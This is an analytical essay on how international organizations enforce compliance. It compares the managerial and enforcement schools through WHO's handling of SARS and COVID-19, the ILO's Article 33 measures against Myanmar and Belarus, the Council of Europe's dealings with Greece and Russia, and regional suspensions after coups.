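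Another cause of violations is weak capacity. A government that promises to cut sulfur emissions has to control power stations and drivers, which takes laws, regulators and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. The last cause is time, because large social and economic changes take years, and a government that is on course can look like a violator in the meantime.

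Chayes and Chayes compared these causes to defenses in court. If a government pleads one in good faith and its treaty partners accept it, strictly speaking there was no violation. Chayes and Chayes called sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy" and preferred technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and transparency. A government has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to find out, even if nobody will punish it.

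They adopted the idea that states usually keep their word as a working assumption, because it helps people who are trying to improve compliance. They thought no count could settle whether it is true, because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait.

### The reply: easy treaties are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally good and enforcement rare, but disputed that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid making treaties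 they expect members to break.

A treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, corresponds to musical difficulty. Downs and his colleagues showed why depth matters with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for a while by cheating. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs for a number of periods, and each period counts for 5 percent less than the one before.

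A treaty holds only if the one-time gain from cheating is no greater than what the cheater loses during the punishment. Over two periods of punishment, the cheater loses about 1.85 times the benefit of one period of cooperation (0.95 + 0.95²), and under endless punishment, 19 times that benefit (0.95 ÷ 0.05). In the model, two periods are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need heavier punishment.

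Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though less neatly. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The world trade system authorized retaliation only once in its first decades, but when members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made authorization nearly automatic. Some violations were plainly deliberate, and neither poverty nor vague wording explains them. Under the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War, two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

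The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are awkward for the theory of Downs and colleagues, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded this but doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but this argument makes their theory harder to refute.

The managerial school predicts that governments will fall short on their outbreak duties mainly where a duty is expensive or vague. Its critics predict that capable governments will also break clear, inexpensive duties when honesty about an outbreak would hurt them.

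### SARS: enforcement without a clause

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. China reported it to WHO only in February 2003, after WHO had heard rumors and asked. The delay broke no WHO rule, because the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The regulations also relied on governments' own reports.

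WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, acted anyway. WHO issued a global alert on March 12, and on April 2 it advised travelers to postpone nonessential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. It had never warned people away from particular places because of an outbreak, and the Regulations gave it no authority to do so. Brundtland also publicly criticized China for not seeking help sooner.

In April a military doctor told journalists that Beijing was hiding cases, and a WHO team there said the city had many more cases than the government admitted. On April 20 China raised its count for Beijing from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. WHO declared the outbreak contained in July, after 774 deaths worldwide.

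Both schools can cite this case as support. WHO imposed no penalty and mostly published information, as the managerial school would recommend. But the warnings emptied flights and hotels, so they worked much like a sanction. The timing suggests that this pressure helped to change China's policy, although the doctor's leak and a new leadership in Beijing may have mattered as much. WHO could also hurt a government simply by publishing what it knew, whereas the IAEA needed North Korea's government to let its inspectors in.

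### What the 2005 Regulations allow

In 2005 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, wrote much of what Brundtland had done into new Regulations. They took effect in 2007 and cover any event that could spread disease across borders. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. WHO can also act without the state's cooperation:

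| Power | Limits |
|---|---|
| Use unofficial reports, such as news stories or doctors' messages | WHO must first consult the state and try to verify the report |
| Ask the state to verify a report | The state has 24 hours to reply and give the information it has |
| Share what it knows with other members if the state refuses WHO's help | The size of the risk must justify it, and WHO must take the state's views into account |
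| Declare an international emergency over the state's objection | If the two sides still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must hear an expert committee before deciding |

These powers are on firmer legal ground than Brundtland's improvisation, but slower to use. WHO must now declare an emergency and consult the committee before it issues non-binding temporary recommendations on travel. The committee should include an expert nominated by the affected state. That state can argue its case but cannot postpone the meeting, and the Director-General has the final say. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although most of the committee advised against it.

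WHO has occasionally exposed an uncooperative government. In September 2019 it announced that Tanzania had not given it details of suspected Ebola cases. Tanzania denied having any Ebola.

### China in early 2020

WHO had much more legal authority in January 2020 than in 2003, but it used that authority more gently. *Mending Dispute Resolution under the International Health Regulations* (Hoffman, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) recounts the dates that a WHO review committee established. Local authorities in Wuhan identified a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on December 29, 2019, and health officials made it public on December 31. WHO asked for information on January 1 and received it two days later, although the Regulations give a state 24 hours to reply. Later studies suggest that the virus had already been circulating for several weeks. By late December there were signs that local officials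 were silencing people who tried to warn others.

Whether China broke its duty to notify depends on a vague rule. The 24-hour limit starts only once the authorities have assessed the event, so officials who delay the assessment also delay the deadline. That fits the managerial account of ambiguity, though here the ambiguity gives officials a reason to delay.

The next two weeks are harder to excuse. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome became public only on January 11, when a team of scientists released it on its own initiative. WHO praised China's openness in public, but its officials complained in internal meetings that China was giving them too little data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. WHO's expert committee split on January 22 and 23 over whether to call the outbreak an emergency. Tedros declared one on January 30,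 two days after meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing.

WHO's restraint probably reflects the fear the second view describes, since it needed China's permission to send experts. We don't know whether open criticism would have produced data sooner. Even if it had, the pandemic might not have gone very differently, because many governments wasted the weeks after the declaration, as Hoffman and colleagues point out. But comparing China with Tanzania suggests that WHO finds it easier to expose a weak state than a powerful one.

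### Lost votes and unused disputes

Two clauses could go further than publicity. Under Article 7 of the WHO Constitution, the Assembly can suspend a member's vote and the services it receives, such as technical help. It can do this for unpaid dues or "in other exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Constitution does not define.

In 1964 more than 30 African and Middle Eastern states used the second ground against South Africa over apartheid. Several Western governments objected that the phrase was too vague, according to Think Global Health (2022), but South Africa lost its vote until 1994. Its delegation walked out of the Assembly, though its prime minister said the country would not leave WHO voluntarily (NZPA-Reuter, *Not Leaving W.H.O*). The World Health Assembly (1965) adopted an amendment that would let it suspend or exclude members for deliberate racial discrimination. Too few governments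 have accepted it, and it was still not in force when WHO reissued its basic texts in 2020.

WHO members did not suspend Russia after it invaded Ukraine. In May 2022, WHO's European members passed a resolution against Russia by 43 votes to 3, and its backers took care to avoid harming the Russian health system, according to Lincoln Daily News' *World Health Organization members pass resolution against Russia*. Later that month, the full Assembly only warned that it might go further. The Devex opinion piece *WHA's Russia vote is a call to side with health, human rights* contrasted this with Somalia, which had lost its vote over less than $15,000.

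Some members feared that isolating Russia would disrupt technical cooperation. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, replied that votes and board seats are political privileges, and that removing them need not affect health programs. This is a good reply, because the managerial objection applies strongly to cutting off services, which would hurt patients, but much less to suspending a vote.

The Assembly suspends votes over money far more readily. In May 2026 one of its committees agreed, without debate, that the United States would lose its vote in May 2027 unless it paid about $280 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The United States announced its withdrawal in January 2025, but WHO still counts it as a member because, when the country joined in 1948, Congress made paying its dues a condition of leaving.

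Nine other members had already lost their votes over unpaid dues. Six of them (Afghanistan, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen) have suffered long civil wars, which supports the claim that penalties tend to hit governments that cannot comply. But Iran, which was $3.29 million in arrears, paid enough in time to keep its vote. So although the threat probably does little in Yemen, it seems to have worked on a government that could pay.

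The other clause, Article 56 of the Regulations, covers disputes between states. They must first negotiate, and can then agree to refer the matter to the Director-General. No state is known to have used the procedure, even over COVID-19. China could have refused arbitration, which needs both sides' consent, and an accuser would have faced the drawbacks described under the first view. Many potential accusers had also broken the Regulations, because several states have done so in responding to nearly every emergency since 2007.

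Scholars disagree about whether to repair the procedure. Hoffman and colleagues proposed quick guidance on what the rules mean, a formal panel, and access to binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice. They expected few cases about late reporting and more about travel bans and trade restrictions. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* favors the managerial approach, arguing that disputes usually concern two states and past events, while pandemics call for continuous review before problems become obvious.

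### Incapacity or choice?

Much of the failure to prepare comes from a lack of capacity. The Regulations gave states until June 2012 to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and 118 of them, more than half, asked for more time. Such gaps can delay detection. In the West African Ebola epidemic, the first known patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but health authorities did not identify the disease until March 2014. A penalty would not have enabled a rural clinic to recognize a virus it had never seen.

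Withholding a report is different, because a government that already knows about an outbreak can tell WHO with little more than a phone call. In 2003, China concealed cases that its own hospitals had counted. By 2020, it had a national system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to Beijing and could sequence a new virus within days, so lack of capacity explains little of the delay.

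Even a deliberate violation may not be the national government's decision. If officials in Wuhan hid the outbreak from their superiors as well as from the world, a penalty on China would not have fallen on the people responsible, though it might still have given Beijing a reason to control them better. The public evidence does not settle how much the national leadership knew in late December.

The incentive to stay silent comes largely from other governments. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country loses 100 units from such restrictions if it reports an outbreak. If it stays silent, there is a 50 percent chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and then the country faces the same restrictions plus a penalty. The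 country loses less on average by reporting only if the penalty exceeds 100 units. If the chance of discovery rises to 90 percent, a penalty of just over 11 units is enough.

Better detection can therefore replace most of the penalty, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and WHO's right to use unofficial reports improves detection. Milder travel restrictions would also encourage governments to report. But unless discovery is certain, some governments will still stand to gain by staying silent about an outbreak, and dialogue alone does not change that.

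### What governments chose after COVID-19

In 2022 WHO members began renegotiating the Regulations and considered more than 300 proposed changes. The United States and the European Union wanted a body to examine compliance. The version that prevailed was closer to a proposal from WHO's African members, many of whom saw the lack of money and medicines as the main problem.

The amended Regulations create a committee of all the states that are party to them. It is to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way, must meet at least every two years, and had to hold its first meeting by September 2026. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes the older dispute system as underused and argues that the new committee is not a robust monitoring body. Governments also created a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries and added a new top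 level of alert, the pandemic emergency. One small change favors disclosure. When a state refuses help and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other members, where the earlier text used "may".

This was nearly all of the managerial school's remedy, but that doesn't prove the school right. Governments that expect to be accused also have reason to prefer a committee that cannot punish, as the third view predicts. The new commitments are also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. States must maintain or increase their health security funding only "subject to applicable law and available resources", so there is little to enforce.

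WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set September 19, 2025 as the date the changes would take effect for most states. By the end of that year, 11 states had rejected them. Seven, including Germany and Canada, said they first needed their parliaments' approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds, although the United States had started the process with its own proposals in 2022.

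The Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It contains no sanctions and states that it gives WHO's staff no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Oversight will depend on a subsidiary body and meetings of the agreement's members. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* warns that most existing tools for checking countries' preparations are voluntary or rely on self-reporting, which governments can manipulate.

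Governments cannot sign the agreement until they settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines that result. It then needs 60 ratifications. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (May 2026) still listed the agreement among the negotiations that needed "courageous steps". Governments left the annex until last, and it is probably the deepest commitment in the agreement, since it would require countries to hand over something valuable in a crisis and trust others to reciprocate.

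## What happened when a clause was used: compliance, defiance or exit

WHO's members settled for a committee that cannot punish anyone. How much they gave up depends on what penalties do once imposed. Officials who hold back from using them fear that the accused state will leave, while the managerial school expects penalties to change little. The ILO has used Article 33 three times and reported on what followed, so its record helps to check both claims.

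Fourteen ILO commissions of inquiry had reported by 2023. No government has challenged a commission's recommendations at the International Court of Justice. Some governments accepted the recommendations but were slow to carry them out, as Zimbabwe was after 2010. Poland came closest to leaving the ILO, after a commission found in 1984 that the country's ban on the trade union Solidarity broke two conventions. It gave notice of withdrawal, postponed its departure and dropped the notice in 1987. Poland legalized Solidarity in 1989, mainly because of strikes and an economic crisis, though the union's leader, Lech Wałęsa, gave the commission some of the credit.

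### What Article 33 replaced

Under the ILO's 1919 rules, once a commission had named economic measures, members could apply them without the Conference's permission. No member ever did, because the ILO appointed its first commission only in 1961, and by then the rules no longer included such measures.

The reform of 1946 replaced them with the present Article 33, which takes two political decisions, one by the Governing Body and one by the Conference. The time between report and resolution has varied a great deal:

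| Case | Commission's report | Article 33 resolution | How the Conference adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1998 | June 2000 | Majority vote |
| Belarus | 2004 | June 2023 | 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions |
| Myanmar | 2023 | June 2025 | Consensus, with objections from four states |

### Myanmar, 1996 to 2013

In June 1996, 25 workers' delegates filed a complaint against Myanmar's military government, according to the US Department of Labor. The authorities were forcing civilians to build roads and railways and to carry supplies for the army. Mathieson (2013), reviewing *Ending Forced Labour in Myanmar* by the former ILO official Richard Horsey, cites an estimate that a million people were forced to work on any given day in the mid-1990s.

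Myanmar's government refused to admit the commission, so it interviewed victims and witnesses along the country's borders. In 1998 the commission recommended that Myanmar change the laws that permitted forced labour, end the practice and punish those responsible. A year later the Conference shut Myanmar out of almost all ILO activity.

In June 2000 the International Labour Conference invoked Article 33 for the first time, against Myanmar, but delayed the measures until the end of November. Ireland's parliament heard that this gave Myanmar's government another chance to comply (Oireachtas, 2000). On October 27 the government issued an order against forced labour, but on November 16 the Governing Body voted overwhelmingly to let the measures take effect. Russia, China, Malaysia and India voted against (IndustriALL, 2000).

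The measures depended on others to act. The Conference recommended that governments, employers and unions review their relations with Myanmar and make sure the state could not use those relations to continue forced labour. It also scheduled a special sitting on the country every year.

Few governments did much in response. The ILO (2005) acknowledged that most had suspended their action by early 2001 because Myanmar had begun to negotiate. The heaviest economic penalties had other origins. The EU had withdrawn trade preferences over forced labour in 1997, and the United States banned new investment that year and most imports in 2003, after an attack on the convoy of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi.

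Companies responded differently. The underwear maker Triumph closed its factory in 2002 after a union campaign, while the oil companies Total and Unocal kept their shares in a gas pipeline. In June 2007 workers' delegates were still accusing American and European firms of creating conditions that favored forced labour, according to a US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

Myanmar accepted a high-level ILO mission in 2001, and in March 2002 it agreed to a permanent ILO liaison officer whose work would cover everything relevant to ending forced labour. Both sides treated the agreement, reproduced in VOA's *Text of ILO Agreement With Burma* (2002), as a first step toward a larger office.

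The arrangement nearly collapsed in 2005, after hardliners replaced the officials the ILO had been dealing with. A visit by a high-level ILO team failed to restart serious talks, and in March the Governing Body told members that their "wait-and-see" attitude could not continue. Later that year Horsey, by then the liaison officer, received death threats, and the government threatened to leave the ILO.

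In June 2006 the Conference gave Myanmar until the end of October to agree to a credible system for handling complaints, according to UN News' *UN labour agency calls on Myanmar to act against forced labour*. Myanmar missed the deadline. The Governing Body then put legal options, including the International Court of Justice, on its agenda for March 2007 and asked the Director-General to send documents to the Security Council, as UN News' *Myanmar* reported. China and Russia vetoed a Council resolution on Myanmar in January 2007, so the Court was the more serious threat. Myanmar signed the complaints agreement in February, a month before the Governing Body's scheduled meeting.

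### Why forced labour fell

Under the 2007 agreement, victims could send complaints to the authorities through the liaison officer. Mathieson, then at Human Rights Watch, found that mass forced labour had declined markedly in the towns and central Myanmar but remained a serious problem in ethnic conflict areas. Mathieson's later article for Myanmar Now, *The war against Myanmar workers*, adds that the army formally released nearly 1,000 child soldiers after 2012.

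The cause of the decline is disputed. Horsey credited a combination of patient negotiation over small steps and enough pressure to make the government move. *Comments on forced labour in Myanmar* (Charlesworth, 2011) attributed the recovery after 2005 to new negotiators, the prospect of an opinion from the Court and pressure from China. BWI (2025), a federation of building workers' unions, credits the ILO's decisions of 2000 and 2006 with helping to curb forced labour under earlier military governments.

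According to Charlesworth, Myanmar prosecuted nobody in 2009 over the complaints the ILO had investigated. Some complainants went to prison. The scholar Nick Cheesman criticized the ILO for sparing the government by blaming local officials, and he documented cases of lawyers who lost their licenses after helping with complaints.

Other changes could also have reduced forced labour. Ceasefires with several ethnic armies lowered the army's need for porters in some regions, and from 2011 a new, nominally civilian government wanted Western sanctions lifted. Nobody has consistent yearly counts that would separate these causes. The dates suggest that pressure played some role, since the order of 2000 and the agreement of 2007 both came just before the Governing Body was due to decide on further measures. But the order alone changed little, and the complaints system probably did more because it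 gave victims an office to go to.

The Conference lifted most of the measures in June 2012 but kept the recommendation to review relations, according to Burma Library. It lifted the rest a year later, as the ILO's *102nd International Labour Conference* (2013) announced. The EU restored Myanmar's trade preferences the following month.

The improvement did not last. Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government let the complaints system expire in December 2018, intending to replace it with a national one, and the army seized power in February 2021.

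### Belarus: 19 years from report to resolution

In 2003, workers' delegates accused Belarus of suppressing independent unions, and an ILO commission upheld the complaint in October 2004. The ILO then spent almost 19 years on yearly reviews and offers of help. The EU withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007, citing the ILO's findings. The government made a few concessions but did not carry out the commission's main recommendations.

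After mass protests over the 2020 presidential election, the authorities went much further. In 2022 they arrested union leaders, and the Supreme Court dissolved the independent unions. In March 2023 the Governing Body froze all dealings with Belarus except those meant to secure compliance, according to Scoop's *Belarus*. The Conference invoked Article 33 that June, with 85 percent of those who voted yes or no in favor, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023).

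By late 2024 the ILO's committee of experts saw a "total lack of progress", according to the ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025). The document's section on what member states had done has only one entry, from Thailand, which reported that no Belarusian had applied for protection there.

The ILO appointed a special envoy in 2025, but Belarus does not recognize his mandate (Charter 97, 2025). In March 2026 the Governing Body voted 40 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to call on the government again to cooperate, according to Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*. Belarus's deputy labour minister attended and denied any violations.

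Belarus has freed some unionists. Reform.news' *ILO Demands That Belarusian Authorities Return Passports to Former Political Prisoners* reports that union leaders Aliaksandr Yarashuk and Henadz Fiadynich left prison on September 11, 2025 and were forcibly taken to Lithuania. They were among 52 prisoners freed in a deal with the United States, which lifted sanctions on Belarus's state airline the same day. The ILO had demanded the unionists' release for years, but the US deal seems to explain the timing better.

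Another 250 political prisoners went free in March 2026. The European Union welcomed this but said that many of those released had not been exonerated and that more than 900 people were still unjustly detained. Yarashuk counted about 20 members of independent unions among the detainees. Bart (November 2026) wrote in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* that nothing fundamental had changed inside the country.

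Two differences from Myanmar's first case may explain the poorer result. By 2023 the unions that the commission had wanted to protect no longer legally existed, so to comply, Belarus would have had to reverse a policy it had already carried out. The ILO also had nobody in Belarus to take workers' complaints, whereas it had opened an office in Myanmar within two years of the resolution.

### Myanmar after the 2021 coup

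The Governing Body appointed a second commission on Myanmar in March 2022. The military authorities did not let it into the country, so it worked from documents and the testimony of 107 witnesses. The ILO's *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023) found that unionists had been killed, tortured and put through sham trials, and that union leaders could no longer do their work. Forced labour had returned on a large scale, with people made to serve as porters and human shields.

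On June 5, 2025, the Conference adopted an Article 33 resolution on Myanmar by consensus. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) reported objections from China, Russia, Laos and Belarus, which had itself been a target of the clause. The junta called the resolution politically motivated, according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025).

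Governments and unions disagreed about how hard to press. Myanmar's garment industry employs about 500,000 people, many of them women, and depends mostly on foreign buyers, so some unionists preferred sanctions on companies linked to the military. Fulcrum's *The International Labour Organisation Has New Options to Push Myanmar’s Regime* likewise examines which economic tools would do the least harm to civilians' livelihoods.

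The junta has made small concessions, releasing three prominent labour activists in October 2025 and nine more in February 2026. The European Union welcomed the releases in *ILC114* (2026), its statement to the Conference in June 2026, but said they fell short of credible progress. It described continuing forced labour and forced recruitment by the army and several other armed groups.

In November 2026 a Myanmar union confederation filed another complaint with the ILO, over a rule that migrant workers abroad send home 25 percent of their wages (Aung Naing 2026, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands*). A year and a half is too short to judge the outcome, since the complaints system in the earlier case came almost seven years after the resolution. But the junta is now fighting a civil war for its survival, and concessions to unions that oppose it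 would be riskier for it than they were in 2007.

### Greece: leaving before the vote

Neither Myanmar nor Belarus left the ILO. Two members did leave the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, after other members turned to its strongest clause. That clause, Article 8 of the Council's Statute, applies to a state that seriously violates human rights or the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers, in which every government has a seat, can suspend the state's right of representation and ask it to withdraw. If the state refuses, the Committee can declare that it is no longer a member. These decisions need two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, so no state has a veto.

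Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967. That September, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought cases against Greece before the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints for the Council of Europe's court in Strasbourg. Because the four governments acted together, none had to accuse Greece alone. The commission heard witnesses and concluded in November 1969 that the Greek security police routinely practiced torture.

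On December 12, 1969, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers met in Paris to consider suspending Greece. Before the Committee could vote, Greece's foreign minister, Panagiotis Pipinelis, announced that his country was leaving the Council. Greece also left the European Convention on Human Rights.

The exit did not end the torture or bring down the regime. Greece remained in NATO, and the United States resumed full arms deliveries in 1970. The junta fell in July 1974, after it backed a coup in Cyprus and the Turkish army invaded the island. Greece rejoined the Council that November.

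Individual Greeks lost fairly little when their government left the Council of Europe. They could not bring complaints to Strasbourg themselves, because Greece did not accept that right until 1985. Other governments could have kept bringing cases, but the junta had already shown that it would not obey the findings.

### Russia: eight years of restraint, then expulsion

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly first used a milder measure against Russia, taking away its delegation's votes in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped sending a delegation, and in 2017 it stopped paying its dues. The Assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019. Supporters of the decision argued that Russia might otherwise leave, and that more than 140 million people would then lose access to the court. They chose restraint to protect the institution and the people who used it, much as the IAEA had over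 Syria.

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers suspended it the next day. On March 15 Russia gave notice of its withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the Committee ended its membership on March 16. The two decisions came so close together that it is hard to say whether the Council expelled Russia or Russia left.

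Russia stopped being a party to the human rights convention on September 16, 2022. The court can still rule on what Russia did before that date, but not on anything Russia has done since. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. A 2022 Russian law bars the authorities from carrying out the court's judgments that took effect after March 15 of that year.

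Russians lost much more than Greeks had. At the end of 2021, about a quarter of the court's pending cases were against Russia. But the right to apply to the court was already losing some of its value, because Russia seldom fixed the underlying problem, though it usually paid the compensation the court ordered. In 2021 it also ignored an order to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Expulsion therefore deprived future victims of a judgment and perhaps some money, but probably not of a change in policy.

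The expulsion did not stop the war either. Far heavier sanctions also failed to stop it, so it would be unfair to judge the clause by that standard alone.

### What research on withdrawal adds

Greece and Russia are only two cases, and in both the government had already decided on conduct that the organization could not accept. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals in data on 493 organizations since 1945. The likelihood of exit depended less on nationalism at home, a common explanation, than on how far a government's preferences differed from those of other members, whether other states had already left, and how democratic the membership was.

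This weakens the claim that enforcement itself drives states out. A government whose preferences differ greatly from other members' is more likely both to leave and to face accusations, so exits will often follow accusations even if the accusations do not cause them. But the study explains withdrawals in general and does not compare accused states with similar unaccused ones, so it cannot show how many accused states would have stayed if the organization had not acted against them.

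Threats to leave are also weaker evidence than departures, because a state can use a threat to bargain for a lighter penalty. Myanmar threatened to leave in 2005 and then signed the complaints agreement, Poland took back its notice, and North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after winning talks with Washington.

The exit rules affect how effective a threat to leave is. An ILO member must give two years' notice, so Nicaragua, which gave notice in February 2025, stays a member until February 2027. A government that leaves is still bound by the conventions it has ratified, for as long as those conventions provide, but it no longer takes part in the meetings where others can question it.

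In *When Do Member State Withdrawals Lead to the Death of International Organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals do not generally kill an organization, though the loss of founding members can hasten its end. The exit of economically powerful states did not have that effect on average. The Council of Europe, for example, survived the exits of Greece and Russia. Neither was among its ten founders, and the other members made up for Russia's dues, about 7 percent of the budget.

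### The effect on the other members

Excluding a violator can fail to change its behavior and still affect other governments by showing them that membership has conditions. No other member followed Greece or Russia out of the Council of Europe, but it is harder to know whether their exits made any government behave better. Turkey's army seized power in 1980, 11 years after Greece left, and the Council neither suspended nor expelled Turkey.

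Keeping a violator as a member also has drawbacks. Belarus still speaks and votes at the ILO, and in 2025 it objected there to the measures against Myanmar. But Myanmar negotiated the liaison office and the complaints system as a member. A violator's membership helped the ILO most when the ILO also had staff in the country.

Under Article 33, the Conference can only recommend measures, so the measures that other members take themselves matter most. ILO findings gave the EU grounds to withdraw trade preferences from Belarus in 2007, and the EU was able to restore Myanmar's in 2013 after the ILO lifted its measures. The EU has kept Myanmar's preferences since the coup, even though it supported the 2025 resolution. Unions were still asking it to withdraw them on November 24, 2026, according to IndustriALL's *EU Myanmar trade* (2026).

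## Does the written rule decide, or the politics? Coups, human rights clauses and Russia in 2022

A clause can go unused because of its wording or because members don't want to use it. In 1974 most UN members wanted to expel South Africa, but a veto stopped them. The EU could withdraw Myanmar's trade preferences today but has chosen not to. It is easier to tell whether the wording or the members' wishes matter more by looking at clauses that organizations use often, because there are more cases to compare.

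Regional organizations suspended member states 96 times between 1990 and 2022, according to Grundsfeld's *In the Eye of the Beholder*, mainly for unconstitutional changes of government, massive human rights violations and attacks on other countries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the political scientists who studied withdrawals, count only 101 suspensions from all formal international organizations between 1939 and 2022, in Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*. Their count covers more organizations and years but is barely larger, so the two probably define suspension differently. Almost 70 percent of the 101 followed what they call political backsliding, meaning coups, serious election irregularities or large losses of democracy and human rights.

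### Why coups are easy to punish

Clauses against coups avoid most of the difficulties that keep other enforcement clauses unused. A coup happens in public on a known date, so nobody has to reveal intelligence or send inspectors to prove it. The new rulers are often weak and want recognition, so other governments have little reason to fear them. The presidents who vote on a suspension could lose office the same way, so each has a personal interest in deterring coups.

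In *The Punishment Phase*, an early draft of their research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) suggested two more reasons. A coup gives other governments a moment to coordinate around, while it might still be reversed. The accused government can also fix the problem alone by restoring civilian rule, whereas settling a trade or border dispute takes at least two governments.

The African Union (AU) has an unusually direct rule. Governments that come to power by unconstitutional means "shall not be allowed to participate in the activities of the Union" (the African Court's *Article 30*). The text requires no complaint and leaves no choice of penalty. The AU suspended 10 countries between 2008 and 2013, compared with four between 2000 and 2007. In July 2013 it was the first international organization to suspend Egypt after the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi, while many Arab leaders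 congratulated the new president.

But the AU has applied the rule unevenly. In 2021 it suspended Mali, Guinea and Sudan after military takeovers. It did not suspend Chad, where the army had installed the late president's son in place of the constitutional successor. Chad was an important military partner against jihadist groups in the region, which probably explains the difference better than the text of Article 30 does.

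Decisions to lift a suspension are even more political. Almost 80 percent of suspended countries eventually return to the same organization, according to Good Authority, sometimes before they have made all the changes members asked for. Saeed and Weldemariam describe Guinea's case in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*. Mamady Doumbouya, who led the 2021 coup, won a presidential election in December 2025. The AU congratulated him and lifted the suspension the following month, although its own charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in such elections. Two months earlier it had suspended Guinea-Bissau immediately after a coup. Saeed and Weldemariam argue that the AU has no stable standard for deciding when a country has restored constitutional order.

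The AU can also disagree with other organizations about whether a coup has happened. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar sided with protesters, and the president fled. The country's constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and handed power to a colonel. The AU called this an unconstitutional change of government and suspended Madagascar, but the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc to which Madagascar also belongs, did not.

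Leaders' shared fear of coups also weakens as more of them take power through coups. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups. Their military governments formed an alliance, then left ECOWAS in January 2025.

When a government takes over the courts or the media gradually, there is no single event for its neighbors to react to. International IDEA's *The Role of Regional Organizations in the Protection of Constitutionalism* argues that regional organizations should pay more attention to these less obvious breaks with the constitution. The AU has widened its definition of unconstitutional change to include manipulation of the constitution, but Saeed and Weldemariam point out that this makes it less clear which changes count as unconstitutional. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé had reset his term limits through a referendum the year before the coup, so the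 soldiers who overthrew him could present themselves as correcting an abuse.

### Which governments escape suspension

To find out which backsliding governments avoid suspension, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas combined data on coups, abrupt changes of regime, flawed elections, worsening human rights and political states of emergency. They counted 2,395 cases of backsliding between 1981 and 2007, each covering one country in one year. Organizations suspended the country in fewer than 1 percent of them.

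That figure understates enforcement in the most serious cases. Nearly half the cases were declines in human rights, and about as many were states of emergency, many of which other governments would never have considered punishing with suspension. The rate for coups alone was probably much higher.

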